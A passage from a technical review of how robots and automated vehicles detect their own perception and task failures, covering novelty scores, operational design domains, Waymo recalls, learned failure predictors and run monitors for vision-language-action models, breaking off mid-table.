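When Farid and colleagues replaced the mugs with bowls, their task-driven detectors picked up a shift after four bowls in simulation and three on the real arm. They also tested a simulated drone in an environment where the obstacles were arranged differently than in training but were no harder for it to avoid. The task-driven detectors flagged 0.1% of the test sets, while a detector based on the highest class probability flagged 100% and one based on the highest raw score flagged 98.6%.

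In another test, they used a fan to blow on a real drone at up to about 5 metres per second. The drone's policy received only depth images, which do not show wind, so no score based on the policy's output could have revealed the problem. The task-driven detectors reported a shift after ten flights at full wind speed. When the gaps between obstacles were narrower, the guaranteed confidence in a shift after ten flights was only 0.81, short of the 0.95 threshold.

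The main drawback is that the robot must perform badly before the detector can raise an alarm. That's acceptable for dropped bowls. Suppose a car's limit is one collision per 1,000 trips. A collision on its first trip in a new city gives a probability of up to 0.14, so the detector wouldn't raise an alarm until the car had a second collision on its second trip. A few safe trips don't show much either. If the new city raised the risk to one in 100, the car would still complete ten trips without a collision 90% of the time. Measuring near misses would help, as Farid and colleagues did by penalizing the drone for flying too close to obstacles. They suggest using predicted penalties in future.

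It seems unwise to replace novelty scores with measured performance in a machine that can hurt people, because a novelty score is available from the first image, before anything has gone wrong. Measured performance can be used later to check which alarms were worth heeding.

### The written limits of operation

Manufacturers also list the conditions in which they have designed an automated vehicle to operate, such as types of road, speeds, areas, weather and times of day. This list is called an operational design domain, a term from SAE J3016, a classification of driving automation by the engineering association SAE International. In J3016, a level 3 system drives by itself within its domain and asks a person to take over when it is about to leave. A level 4 system must manage without that person, and a level 5 system has no such limits on where it can drive. J3016 only defines terms, so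 it doesn't set a standard for how reliably a vehicle must recognise the edge of its domain.

ISO 21448, an international safety standard, covers hazards that arise without anything breaking, because the specification, sensors or algorithms were inadequate. Under the standard, engineers classify scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous, and try to reduce both the known and the unknown hazards. This classification resembles the table of driving scenes, but "known" here means known to the engineers. They may know about flooded streets even if the training data contain none.

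Some limits are easy to check. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* gives the example of software intended only for Germany. If half of all out-of-scope uses happen outside Germany, and a check of the vehicle's position catches 99% of those, it catches 49.5% of all out-of-scope uses. Nobody can give such a figure for a general novelty detector. Out-of-scope uses within Germany are harder to detect. Being inside the intended domain also doesn't guarantee competence, as the Tempe crash showed.

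Current rules require vehicles to recognise these limits. UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping and has been in force since 2021, requires the system to recognise all situations in which it must return control to the driver. The manufacturer declares which types of situation count, so in practice the system has to recognise those on a list rather than every imaginable situation, which no detector could do. The European Union's 2022 rules for fully automated vehicles require the driving system to recognise the boundaries of its domain, respond when one of the domain's conditions no longer holds, and anticipate when it will leave the domain.

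The UN forum for vehicle rules adopted a broader regulation, the first international one for fully driverless systems, on June 24, 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). It requires these systems to drive at least as well as a competent human driver. UN News (2026) expected it to take effect in about a month, but the official United Nations notice (2026) of Draft Regulation 185 gives countries six months from July 30 to object. The regulation therefore cannot enter into force before the end of January 2027, and it will not if more than a fifth of the participating countries object.

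The UN's companion global technical regulation holds vehicles to the same standard, that of a competent driver within the defined domain, according to *The UN GTR for ADS* by the security company AUTOCRYPT. A manufacturer that chooses a narrow domain therefore has less to prove, but its vehicles will reach the domain's limits more often, so it matters more that they recognise them.

A vehicle can detect a dangerous condition and still respond unsafely, as recent recalls by the robotaxi company Waymo show. In April 2026, one of its empty cars drove into floodwater on a road with a 40 mph limit in San Antonio, and WPXI's *Waymo recalls 3,800 robotaxis after glitch caused vehicles to enter flooded roads* (2026) reports that the water swept it away. Another empty Waymo had needed rescuing from high water in the city 16 days earlier. Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles. The software had detected the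 hazard and slowed the car but still let it continue into the water, according to IBTimes UK's *Why Did Waymo Recall 3,800 Robotaxis?* (2026). A better novelty detector might not have helped, because the fault was in how the car responded to the hazard.

As an interim remedy, Waymo tightened the weather limits on where its cars operate and updated their maps. This also keeps cars off passable streets, but it doesn't rely on the software to judge which water is too deep. The full remedy was still in development when the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars* (2026) reported on the recall in May.

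Limits on weather and location are less effective at handling temporary changes to the road. Waymo issued another recall after its robotaxis drove past ramp-closure signs into freeway construction zones (CBS News, *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*). In November 2026 it recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles because some had entered closed freeway lanes and some had failed to stay stopped for police hand signals (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). A car can enter a closed lane on a mapped road, in good weather and at a permitted speed, so it would still be inside a domain defined only by those conditions.

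## Predicting when perception will be wrong

A novelty detector does not flag errors in familiar scenes. A team that has recorded such errors can use them and the perception model's successes to train a second model, called a failure predictor. It estimates how likely the perception model is to fail on the next input.

### Learning from a record of errors

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2014), in *Predicting Failures of Vision Systems*, built a simple failure predictor called ALERT. They ran an existing vision system on a set of images and measured its accuracy on each one, for instance as the share of pixels it labelled correctly. They then trained a support vector machine to predict that accuracy from 14 general descriptions of the image, such as its colours, textures and lines. At run time ALERT receives only the image, so it can reject a bad one before the vision system uses any computing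 time on it. Engineers can also attach ALERT to a system whose inner workings they don't know.

The test systems labelled regions of an image, estimated the orientation of a camera in a room, or predicted how memorable a photograph was. In each case, discarding the images that ALERT rated worst improved the average result. But where the vision system had its own confidence score, that score often did better than ALERT, and the sum of the two did better than either. This supports combining a second model's prediction with the first model's confidence score rather than replacing one with the other.

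ALERT did better when the systems faced kinds of object that they had not trained on. Zhang and colleagues took classifiers for attributes such as "wearing sunglasses", trained ALERT on the mistakes they made with one set of new categories, and tested it on another set. On most of the four datasets, ALERT predicted mistakes clearly better than the classifiers' own confidence did. ALERT had trained on examples of the classifiers failing to generalise, which the classifiers themselves had never seen.

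Zhang and colleagues also awarded 1 point for a right answer, −0.5 for a wrong one and 0 for declining. They report that ALERT raised the score up to sevenfold, with a pass mark that counted 65% of the answers as right. These two figures can't both be correct, because always answering would score 0.65 − 0.35 × 0.5 = 0.475 points per image, and even a perfect predictor could score only 0.65. The gain would be possible if 35% of the answers counted as right. Their results for other penalties are more useful. In one of six tests, ALERT was worth using until the penalty for a wrong answer reached nine times the reward for a right one. In the other five, that limit was between 0.67 and 2.34 times the reward, and beyond it the best policy was to decline every image. The invented car, for which a collision is 1,000 times as bad as a needless stop, would need a far better predictor.

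### What an alarm is worth

Suppose a perception system gets 50 of 1,000 inputs wrong. Its failure predictor catches 80% of the errors and raises a false alarm on 10% of the correct outputs.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong output | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Correct output | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

If the machine declines to act whenever there is an alarm, the error rate among the outputs it accepts falls from 5% to about 1.2% (10 of 865). It declines 135 inputs, 95 of which it had right. Refusing 135 inputs to avoid 40 errors is worthwhile if an error does more than about 3.4 times as much harm as a refusal.

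When the perception system makes fewer errors, a larger share of the same predictor's alarms are false. With only 5 errors in 1,000, the predictor would catch 4 of them and raise about 100 false alarms, so 96% of its alarms would be false. An error would then have to be about 26 times as bad as a refusal for it to be worth refusing at every alarm.

The 1.2% error rate among accepted outputs may also be far too high. If each error were an unseen obstacle in the hypothetical car's path, the car should stop whenever the probability of an obstacle is above about 0.001, so it should stop even when the predictor raises no alarm. To bring the error rate among accepted outputs below 0.1% with the same rate of false alarms, the predictor would have to catch 98.3% of all perception errors.

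### Alarms in flight

Daftry and colleagues flew a drone through forest that used one forward-facing camera to avoid trees. Software on the ground estimated depth by comparing successive frames, then scored 78 candidate paths, each 5 metres long, for the risk of a collision. A failure predictor estimated, from the images alone, what share of those paths the software would correctly classify as clear or blocked. A depth error that affected none of the paths therefore didn't count as a failure.

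To get the right answers for training, the researchers mounted a stereo camera, which measures depth by comparing two simultaneous views, beside the drone's own camera. They scored the paths with both depth maps during the same flights and treated the stereo scores as the truth, so nobody had to label images by hand. They collected 60,000 images in summer and winter, and used 50,000 for training and 10,000 for validation. They kept continuous stretches of video together because shuffling the frames would have put nearly identical images in both sets and made the predictor look better than it was.

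The predictor is a neural network with two streams. One processes a single frame, which can show overexposure. The other processes optical flow, the apparent movement of each pixel between frames, which can show a fast rotation. A final layer merges the streams into a list of features, which a support vector machine turns into a score from 0 to 1, with higher scores for less reliable images. There was too little forest data to train both streams from scratch, so the researchers first trained one on ImageNet and the other on about 20,000 videos of human actions.

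When the score exceeded 0.5, the drone abandoned its plan and began an emergency manoeuvre. It moved across the camera's line of sight in different directions, without rotating, in three-second bursts until the score improved. The researchers designed these movements by hand to address two known weaknesses, sudden rotation and bad exposure.

The depth software also calculated a variance for every pixel, so Daftry and colleagues could compare the predictor with that variance. The predictor did better on error-versus-rejection curves. It also did better with two other depth estimators, and for the least accurate of the three, the estimator's own variance was hardly better than chance. Zhang and colleagues usually found the reverse. A plausible reason is that the usefulness of a system's own confidence varies greatly between systems, so engineers have to measure it for each one.

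For the flight tests, the researchers tethered the drone to comply with federal rules and flew it at 1.5 metres per second. They measured how far it flew before the pilot had to step in to prevent a crash. The drone averaged over 1,000 metres with the predictor, significantly farther than without it, and the difference was larger where the trees were denser.

The flights don't separate the value of the predictor from the value of the manoeuvres. Software that estimates depth from a single moving camera needs the camera to change position, so a drone that moved sideways at random intervals might also have flown farther. Flights with random alarms at the same rate would have tested this. The researchers also couldn't count false alarms, because they had no stereo depth during these flights. They do show examples of sensible alarms, for overexposed frames, strong rotations and open ground, which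 the predictor had not encountered before.

### Which part of the image is wrong

*IVOA* (Rabiee and Biswas, 2019) predicts where in the image a wheeled robot's stereo vision will fail, and how. For each patch of 100 by 100 pixels, its network estimates the probability of four outcomes: a false obstacle, a missed obstacle, a correctly detected obstacle and correctly detected clear ground. Knowing where errors are likely can help the robot choose a direction that is still safe, whereas a single score for the whole image can only indicate that the camera is unreliable. Separating false obstacles from missed ones also helps a planner, because a false obstacle usually delays the robot, while a missed one can cause a collision.

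A Kinect depth camera provided the ground truth for training. At each point on a grid in front of the robot, software compared the stereo system's judgement of whether the ground within 10 centimetres was clear with the Kinect's. The researchers drove the robot more than 1.4 kilometres by joystick and obtained about 6 million labelled patches from 120,000 frames. Only training requires the Kinect, so a fleet owner could fit one to a few robots and copy the trained predictor to the rest.

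The predictor learns the faults of a particular system. Rabiee and Biswas trained one for each of two stereo methods and ran both methods on the same scene. Both methods mistook a reflection on a tiled floor for an obstacle, but only one missed a textureless wall. The predictors correctly anticipated which of these errors each method would make. A novelty detector that scored only the image would have given the same result for both methods.

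Labels can also come from the robot's own later data. *Introspective perception for mobile robots* applies this to software that tracks landmarks to build a map and locate the camera in it. Estimates of a landmark's position usually improve as the robot gathers more views. Software can then calculate where the landmark should have appeared in an image and record, as an error, the distance between that point and where the tracking software found it.

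A second network then predicts such errors from the image. If c is the predicted error for a landmark, on a scale from 0 to 1, the mapping software sets

θ = θₘₐₓ × (1 − c) / (1 + c),

where θ limits how strongly a mismatch at that landmark can shift the estimated camera position. A landmark with c = 0 keeps its full influence, one with c = 0.5 keeps a third of it, and one with c = 1 has none. The robot doesn't have to stop or call for help, because its position now depends mostly on the landmarks that the network rates as reliable.

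### From wrong depth to failed journeys

A robot can misjudge the depth of a distant wall and still arrive on time. To plan a route, it needs the probability that perception errors will make it fail on a particular stretch. Robots rarely fail, though, so there are few examples from which to learn this. Rabiee, Basich and colleagues (2022), in *Competence-Aware Path Planning via Introspective Perception*, divided the prediction into two parts:

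P(failure | image) = Σ P(failure | perception errors) × P(perception errors | image),

where the sum runs over the possible perception errors. Plentiful depth labels train the part that goes from images to perception errors, so the scarce examples of failed journeys only have to train the part that goes from perception errors to failures.

In one system, a network selects the image patches where depth is probably wrong. Two other networks then estimate the chance of failure from those patches, one using them together and the other using each separately. The planner uses the result only if both networks find that failure is likely. Because these two networks never receive the rest of the image, they are less likely to memorise the look of one building.

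The planner stores a map of places joined by links, each with a travel time and a probability of failure. It chooses the route with the lowest expected cost, including the cost of recovering from failures. After each pass along a link, it updates the odds of failure, which are p / (1 − p):

new odds = old odds × odds predicted from the images / starting odds.

Suppose a planner starts by giving a link a 1% chance of failure, and images from the first pass raise that estimate to 70%. If the images from the second pass also give 70%, the estimate jumps to 99.8%. This calculation treats the second pass as independent evidence, but the same harmless reflection could produce the same wrong prediction both times, leaving the planner nearly certain of a mistake.

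Rabiee and colleagues compared this planner with one that only counts past failures on each link, and so can avoid a place only after failing there. Neither planner had visited the test environments before.

| Test | Tasks | Completed with predicted failures | Completed with counted failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated town | 100 | 97% | 83% |
| Indoor maze, real robot | 11 | 100% | 73% |
| One floor of a building, real robot | 20 | 100% | 80% |

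In the simulated town, the predicting planner avoided 14 of 15 catastrophic failures, such as collisions, while the counting planner avoided 9. The tests on a real robot also favor the predicting planner, but they are small, and the difference in the maze comes from three tasks.

The researchers also trained a single network to predict failed journeys directly from whole images. It matched the two-part system in the town where both had trained but did much worse in a new one, which is good evidence for learning about perception errors first. But the two-part system correctly predicted only a little over 70% of failures in the new town, and most of its mistakes involved causes that looked very different from those in its training data.

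### The same road again

Counting past results is more useful for a vehicle that repeats one route. In *Learn from experience*, Gurău, Rao and colleagues (2017) used eight drives of the same route in Milton Keynes, England, totalling 60 kilometres over six months. They recorded a pedestrian detector's successes and mistakes at each place along the route. After k successes in n observations at a place, they modelled the detector's success rate there with a Beta(1 + k, 1 + n − k) distribution, which is flat before any observations and narrows as observations accumulate.

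The car then calculates the chance that the success rate is below a chosen limit, such as 0.6. After one success in one observation that chance is 0.36, and after eight successes in ten it is 0.12. If driving with a failing detector is three times as bad as a needless handover, the car should drive only when the chance is below 0.25. It would therefore hand over to a person after the single observation and drive after the ten.

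One version of the method used all past observations near a place. Another used only those from images that resembled the current one, so that a drive at night would draw mainly on earlier drives at night. With one detector, a limit of 0.6 and equal penalties, the version that matched images let the car drive for 41% of the frames. The detector made at least one mistake in 30% of those frames (calculated from the published figures), compared with about 43% of all frames. The version based on place alone reduced the share of frames with a mistake to 21%, but let the car drive for only 7% of the frames. These gains are modest given that the car could not drive most of the route, although the test was strict because one false detection anywhere in the image counted as a failure.

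Frequent handovers are a more practical obstacle. In one setting, the car went an average of 1 metre between changes of control. Gurău and colleagues cite research showing that a driver can need 15 seconds to take over and 40 seconds to steady the car. Records based on place alone have an advantage here because they are available before the trip starts, so an operator could already know about a bicycle rack that the detector always misidentifies as a person.

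### The case for a second model

The argument for a separate failure predictor has five premises.

1. Training usually rewards a perception model for right answers, and does not specifically reward it for low confidence when it is wrong.
2. Its errors recur in certain conditions, such as glare, fast rotation and surfaces without texture.
3. A second model can recognise some of these conditions in the input, even when it could not work out the right answer.
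4. Another sensor, a later view or a person can establish, for training, when the first model was wrong.
5. Conditions in use will resemble those in the training record.

It follows that a second model trained on this record can catch some errors that the first model's confidence does not reveal.

Recent driving research shows why a model's own confidence may not be enough. In *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026), an ensemble's average probability for a partly hidden stop sign in heavy rain stayed near zero for a substantial distance. An ensemble should also output a value near zero when there is no stop sign, so a car could not use that number to distinguish an absent sign from an undetected one. A predictor trained on missed signs in heavy rain might flag the image, though this result does not show that it would.

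The assumption that errors recur is well supported. When Rabiee and Biswas grouped the failures that their predictor was most confident about, they found two main causes: reflections and glare, and dark strips at the bottom of walls. The weakest assumption is that future conditions will resemble those in the record. Sunlight interferes with the Kinect's infrared camera, so the researchers could collect outdoor training data only when there was little sun. Their record therefore lacks the bright conditions in which outdoor glare is likely to be worst.

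### Who checks the checker?

A failure predictor also makes mistakes. If mistakes are a reason to add a second model, they seem to be a reason to add a third, and so on without end.

Rabiee and Biswas also checked the predictor itself by running each patch through the network 20 times with Monte Carlo dropout and ignoring predictions that varied too much. Keeping the most consistent 70% raised average accuracy to more than 96%, an improvement of about 6% over using no filter. But the robot still has to handle the other 30%, and dropout can be overconfident too, as Ovadia and colleagues found with distorted photographs.

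Additional predictors help only if they catch errors that the others miss. Suppose a second predictor with the same rates examines the 865 outputs that the first one accepted. If its mistakes are independent of the first's, it catches 8 of the 10 remaining errors, which lowers the error rate among accepted outputs to about 0.26%, but it also raises about 86 more false alarms. If it was trained on the same record as the first, it may miss the same 10 errors and add only false alarms.

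In practice, engineers can stop the regress by comparing the predictor's alarms with depth camera readings or human labels on new data and calculating how often the predictor is wrong. The predictor can be fallible as long as its error rate is known and low enough for the task. The objection still holds against any claim that a stack of models can certify itself.

The measurements can also be wrong. Gurău and colleagues used a laser-based pedestrian detector as their source of truth. On 3,627 hand-labelled pedestrians, scores based on the laser agreed closely with scores based on the labels, but the laser missed some pedestrians that the camera had correctly detected. The researchers suspect this made their more advanced camera detector look less accurate than the older one. A predictor trained on such data would learn to raise alarms where the camera was right. It would be worse if both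 the laser and the camera missed a pedestrian, because the error would not be recorded.

### Shared blind spots

The perception model and the predictor usually receive the same image. If the image contains no sign of a hazard, neither can detect it. The predictor can still flag a frame that is black or washed out, but it is unlikely to flag a clear, ordinary image of a pedestrian at the kerb who is about to step out.

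The models may also share gaps in their training. *Introspective perception for mobile robots* acknowledges that its predictor is prone to errors on unfamiliar inputs and proposes to keep collecting labels wherever the robots work. That helps on later visits to a place, but the predictor may still be wrong on the first visit.

A high overall catch rate can hide this overlap. Suppose the first model already has low confidence in 40 of its 50 errors, and the predictor catches those same 40. The predictor has caught 80% of the errors but none of the 10 that the first model made confidently. Engineers should therefore report separately how many of the first model's confident errors the predictor catches.

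Designers can reduce the overlap by giving the predictor information that the first model does not use, such as motion, location or the history of its outputs. In Tempe, the predictor could have used the changing labels, but only if someone had already recorded the software's earlier wrong path predictions for people crossing mid-block as errors.

### Why not fix the first model?

Even when a second model can predict a vision system's errors, engineers may not be able to prevent them by training the system better. Zhang and colleagues note that many vision systems do not learn at all. A stereo system that works by geometry, for instance, has no training to improve. And when a system labels every pixel in an image, knowing that the result is bad gives little information about the right labels.

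Detecting an error is easier than correcting it, even when there are only two possible answers. Suppose each of the 1,000 outputs in the earlier table is a yes or a no. Reversing the answer at every alarm would correct 40 errors but create 95 new ones, raising the total from 50 to 105. Handing the same 135 cases to a reliable person would leave only 10 errors. Reversal would help only if more than half the alarms were right, but handing cases over can be worthwhile even when most alarms are false.

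The objection is still partly right. Zhang and colleagues tested ALERT on a system that predicts how memorable a photograph is. That system already used many of the same image features as ALERT, and ALERT was less effective there. When the first model makes good use of the available information, a second model can add less. Failure predictors can also help engineers find what to repair, as the groups of glare and dark wall edges did.

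Any such repair changes the errors that the predictor has to predict. *Introspective perception for mobile robots* says the predictor needs retraining when the perception software changes, but assumes small updates will require only small adjustments. Engineers would have to test that assumption after each update, because a predictor trained on the old software might keep warning about glare that no longer causes errors and miss new errors that the update introduced.

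## Predicting when a robot's course of action will fail

A failure predictor for perception assesses one image at a time. But a robot arm putting away dishes makes hundreds of small movements, and it can drop a plate even if its camera software has identified everything correctly. Researchers have therefore built monitors that track a whole attempt at a task, called a run, and raise an alarm if the run seems likely to fail.

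Most recent monitors are for vision-language-action models (VLAs). A VLA is a single neural network that takes camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the carrot in the bowl", and outputs the robot's movements. OpenVLA picks each movement from a fixed set of options and gives every option a probability, much as a language model does with words. Others, including π0 and π0.5, start from random numbers and refine them into a movement, so they output no such probabilities. VLAs often plan several movements at once, as an "action chunk". Lee and Har (2026), in *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models*, had π0.5 plan ten movements at a time in simulation and execute all ten before it received a new image.

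### How a run differs from a single prediction

Errors can build up over a run, as they did when the robot arm strayed from its usual path, or start late. In one of Lee and Har's simulated runs, π0.5 picked up a bowl correctly but then put it where the plate had been in training, although the plate had moved. That run is labeled only "failed", so a monitor that learns from such records has to infer which movements caused the failure.

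A policy's confidence in its next movement is a poor guide to the outcome. If a robot can move past a cup on either side, half of its sampled plans may go left and half right, and all of them may succeed. The plans can just as easily agree on the wrong place to put a bowl. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (Park, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested four scores built from OpenVLA's own probabilities. Their balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes not flagged, was between 0.49 and 0.53, where 0.5 is chance.

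An alarm is useful only if it comes before the failure. Lee and Har measure earliness as the share of the run that has passed at the first alarm, averaged over the failures the monitor caught. This number can be misleading when the monitor is inaccurate. In one set of simulated scenes with altered surroundings, a monitor raised its alarms after 3.6% of the run, but its balanced accuracy was 0.51, close to chance. It was reacting to the scene before the robot had done much. Lee and Har leave such cases out of their averages, but even a valid figure doesn't show whether there was still time to prevent the failure.

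### Watching what the robot does

*Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (2024) introduced Sentinel, which runs two detectors in parallel. One checks whether successive plans agree. Suppose a policy plans 16 movements, executes eight and plans again. Both plans cover movements 9 to 16. Sentinel samples a batch of plans each time and measures how far apart the two batches are on the movements they share. The hypothesis is that large distances precede failure. Comparing batches instead of single plans avoids false alarms when a robot can pass a cup on either side. If half the plans go left and half go right both times, the distance is about zero.

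A robot can also fail consistently, for instance by pushing steadily against a door that won't open. Sentinel's other detector is a vision-language model, which answers questions about images in words. Sentinel uses it to judge whether the task is progressing. Agia (2026), in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, stresses that neither detector needs recorded failures. He tested Sentinel on simulated tasks such as closing a box and covering an object, and on a real robot that tucked in a chair.

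Sentinel's consistency check did much worse when Park and colleagues applied it to VLAs. In simulation, its balanced accuracy was 0.62 to 0.67 on tasks the monitors had trained on and 0.49 to 0.62 on new ones. The test was not quite fair, because the researchers ran the consistency check without the vision-language model. Also, one of the three VLAs, OpenVLA, plans a single movement at a time, so its plans don't overlap and the researchers had to compare neighbouring steps instead.

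A vision-language model, tested separately with a different prompt and set-up from Sentinel's, reached 0.71 but needed 2.3 seconds for each judgement. An arm moving at 10 centimetres per second travels 23 centimetres in that time. The test counted a run as a failure if the model judged any single frame to be a failure, which gives a long run many chances of a false alarm.

### Reading the policy's internal features

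A monitor can also predict failure from the numbers a VLA computes internally when choosing a movement. *SAFE* (2025) reports that these numbers contain information about success and failure that carries over between tasks. Its monitor is a small network that turns them into one score, the likelihood that the run will fail. Training uses both successful and failed runs and leaves the VLA unchanged. The researchers tested the monitor on OpenVLA, π0 and π0-FAST, in simulation and on real robots.

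SAFE's training has an obvious weakness. It labels every step of a failed run as a failure, including the steps in which the robot correctly picked up the bowl. Park and colleagues built their own monitor, Hide-and-Seek, to avoid this. It too learns only from whether whole runs succeeded, but the training compares peaks:

penalty = max(0, margin − highest score in the failed run + highest score in the successful run).

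With a margin of 1, a peak score of 0.9 in the failed run and 0.3 in the successful run give a penalty of 0.4. Training can lower this penalty by raising the score at whichever step of the failed run scores highest, without knowing in advance which step that is. A further term takes the step where the score rises most sharply as the start of the failure, and pushes the average score after that step above the average before it. When the researchers labelled every step of a run alike and kept the other settings, balanced accuracy fell by about 19 percentage points with both OpenVLA and π0.

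### Scoring how unusual the run is

Another approach uses only successful runs and treats departures from them as a warning. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) introduced the FAIL-Detect method, which takes this approach. Its LogpZO score reflects how probable the robot's current situation is, based on successful runs.

Römer, Kobras and colleagues proposed a related method, FIPER, which uses two scores, in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025). The first, random network distillation (RND), uses features from successful runs to train a small network to copy the output of a fixed network with random weights. The small network copies well on features like those it trained on, so a large copying error means that the situation is unfamiliar. The second, action conditional entropy (ACE), divides space into small boxes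 and measures how widely the sampled plans spread the robot's hand among them. The entropy is 0 if all ten plans put the hand in the same box, and 1 bit if five put it in one box to the left of the cup and five in one box to the right, even if both ways are safe.

Park and colleagues compared monitors from all these approaches. The table gives the monitors' balanced accuracy on tasks they had trained on, then on new tasks. The two columns on the right come from a real xArm 6 arm, on which π0.5 succeeded in just over 60% of runs.

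| Monitor | OpenVLA, simulated | π0, simulated | π0.5, simulated | π0.5, real arm, cubes | π0.5, real arm, kitchen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentinel's consistency check | 0.67 / 0.62 | 0.62 / 0.49 | 0.62 / 0.59 | Not tested | Not tested |
| SAFE (simpler of two versions) | 0.82 / 0.78 | 0.87 / 0.80 | 0.79 / 0.64 | 0.99 / 0.80 | 0.78 / 0.88 |
| LogpZO | 0.66 / 0.55 | 0.79 / 0.68 | 0.62 / 0.67 | 0.70 / 0.66 | 0.90 / 0.84 |
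| Hide-and-Seek | 0.85 / 0.83 | 0.89 / 0.89 | 0.86 / 0.71 | 0.97 / 0.91 | 0.97 / 0.97 |

SAFE works on new tasks, though usually less well. On the real arm, its score fell from nearly perfect on familiar cube tasks to 0.80 on new ones. Hide-and-Seek held up better, but its inventors ran the comparison. They left Sentinel's check out of the real-arm tests because sampling many plans took too long, so Sentinel's poor results come only from simulation.

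The false-alarm rates behind these figures are high. The researchers averaged results over thresholds meant to give false alarms in 15%, 20% and 25% of successful runs. If the actual rate was 20%, Hide-and-Seek's score of 0.83 with OpenVLA on new tasks means it caught about 87% of failures. A household robot that stopped for no reason in one of every five successful runs would annoy its users.

Park and colleagues also found that Hide-and-Seek raises its alarms near the moment a failure begins, based on simulated videos in which a language model had marked that moment. This may leave enough time to retry a missed grasp, but it is too late when a glass is already slipping from the robot's grip.

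### Changing the policy's weights slightly

Sampling many plans from one VLA mixes up two things: the robot may have several good options, or it may not know what to do. An ensemble of separately trained VLAs would help to tell these apart, but such large networks are expensive to train and store. Lee and Har imitate an ensemble by making small random changes to some of the weights of a finished VLA. Their method, perturbation-based failure detection (PFD), works in four steps:

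1. Make four altered copies of the policy and keep the original.
2. Give all five the same image, instruction and starting noise, so that differences in their plans come only from the weights.
3. Calculate the variance of each planned movement across the five, and average it over the plan.
4. Average the result over the last five plans, and raise an alarm if it passes a threshold.

The robot always executes the original policy's plan. Lee and Har tested PFD with π0.5 on 6,000 simulated runs in which they moved objects, changed the surroundings or altered the objects' appearance. PFD's average AUROC was 0.87, compared with 0.84 for ACE, 0.81 for the variance of ordinary sampled plans and 0.74 for RND. In the failed runs it caught, PFD raised its first alarm 56% of the way through on average.

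The methods ranked differently on a real robot arm. Lee and Har trained π0.5 to put a green cup in a box, then tested it with a black cup in 30 successful and 20 failed runs. RND had the highest AUROC at 0.95, followed by PFD at 0.86, so PFD's overall lead comes from simulation. RND's balanced accuracy of 0.908 means it caught either 17 failures with one false alarm or 19 with four. On average, its alarms came 60% of the way through a run. Lee and Har suggest that RND did well because the robot had a single task in a constrained setting, where an unusual situation is more likely to be a failure.

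### From resemblance to a chance of success

*VLAConf* (Huang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) first estimates how unusual a situation is, then separately estimates how likely the robot is to succeed. The first stage measures how often similar situations appeared in successful demonstrations. Each moment in the demonstrations gets a random list of +1s and −1s, and a small network learns to predict the list from the features of the robot's vision-language-action (VLA) model. If a situation occurred n times, with n different lists, the network's best prediction is the average of those lists. The score is the average square of the predicted entries, which is about 1/n. A situation seen once scores about 1, and one seen a hundred times scores about 0.01.

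The network also receives the step number, because an open gripper is normal before a grasp but a bad sign after the robot should have lifted something. Platt scaling then converts the score into a probability of success. Only this stage uses recorded failures, and 50 labelled runs per group of tasks were enough in the tests with π0.5.

In simulation, VLAConf had a Brier score of 0.068 and an AUROC of 0.88. Always predicting the average success rate gave a Brier score of 0.094. A simple classifier trained on the same 50 runs had almost as good a Brier score as VLAConf, 0.072, but an AUROC of only 0.73. Always predicting the average gave the lowest calibration error of all, as with the assessor that always stated 0.70.

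The simulated results may be inflated, because Huang and colleagues scored each run at its halfway point. For a successful run, that meant halfway to the moment of success, which a robot can't know in advance. Failed runs usually last longer, so their first halves contain more steps, and the highest score tends to rise with the number of steps. Part of the AUROC may come from this difference in length. Without the step number, watching the first half of a run improved the Brier score only slightly, from 0.090 for an estimate made before the start to 0.088. Either the step number is very informative or it helps reveal the run's length.

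The tests on a real Franka arm give little support. They covered 151 runs, with no other method for comparison.

| Task | Successes | VLAConf's Brier score | Brier score from always stating the task's success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put a cup on a table | 48 of 50 | 0.053 | 0.038 |
| Put a toy duck in a cooker | 43 of 53 | 0.155 | 0.153 |
| Fold a towel | 24 of 48 | 0.271 | 0.250 |

The right-hand column follows from the success counts, so it has the benefit of rates that nobody knew beforehand. Even so, these figures don't support Huang and colleagues' claim that VLAConf "remains effective" on the real robot.

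### Training the policy's own confidence

The monitors described so far don't change the policy, but *CalVLA* (Godwin, 2026) trains the policy, OpenVLA, so that its own probabilities can warn of failure. Godwin paired moments from successful and failed runs of the same task, at about the same fraction of the way through each run, and trained OpenVLA to be more confident in the successful one by a margin of 0.2. If its confidence was 0.7 in the success and 0.6 in the failure, the penalty was (0.2 − 0.1)² = 0.01.

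Before this training, the AUROC was 0.45, so OpenVLA was if anything slightly more confident when it was going to fail. Afterwards the AUROC was 0.74, but average success over three training runs fell from 58 to 55 of 100 simulated tasks. OpenVLA uses the same probabilities to express its confidence and to choose its movements, so changing them may have changed what the robot did. With only three training runs, the drop could also be due to chance.

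Godwin also trained a simple classifier on the unchanged OpenVLA's features. Its AUROC was 0.64, but the 95% interval for the difference from CalVLA ran from −0.01 to 0.20, so it is unclear which is better. The separate classifier seems the safer choice for now, because it cannot make the robot worse at its job. All of Godwin's evidence comes from simulation, and he tested neither an alarm threshold nor calibration.

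### New objects and reworded instructions

A monitor trained on tidy scenes may fail in cluttered ones. In *SAFECAST*, Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) extended SAFE by adding distracting objects to scenes or rewording instructions without changing the task. They ran the VLA again under these conditions and used the new runs to train the monitor and set its threshold. They then tested the monitor under stronger changes, including new objects, new tasks and different lighting.

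The results are F1 scores, which combine the share of alarms that are correct with the share of failures caught. The scores are averaged over nine thresholds, including some that would cause very frequent false alarms.

| Monitor | π0, simulated | OpenVLA, simulated | π0, real arm | π0-FAST, real arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
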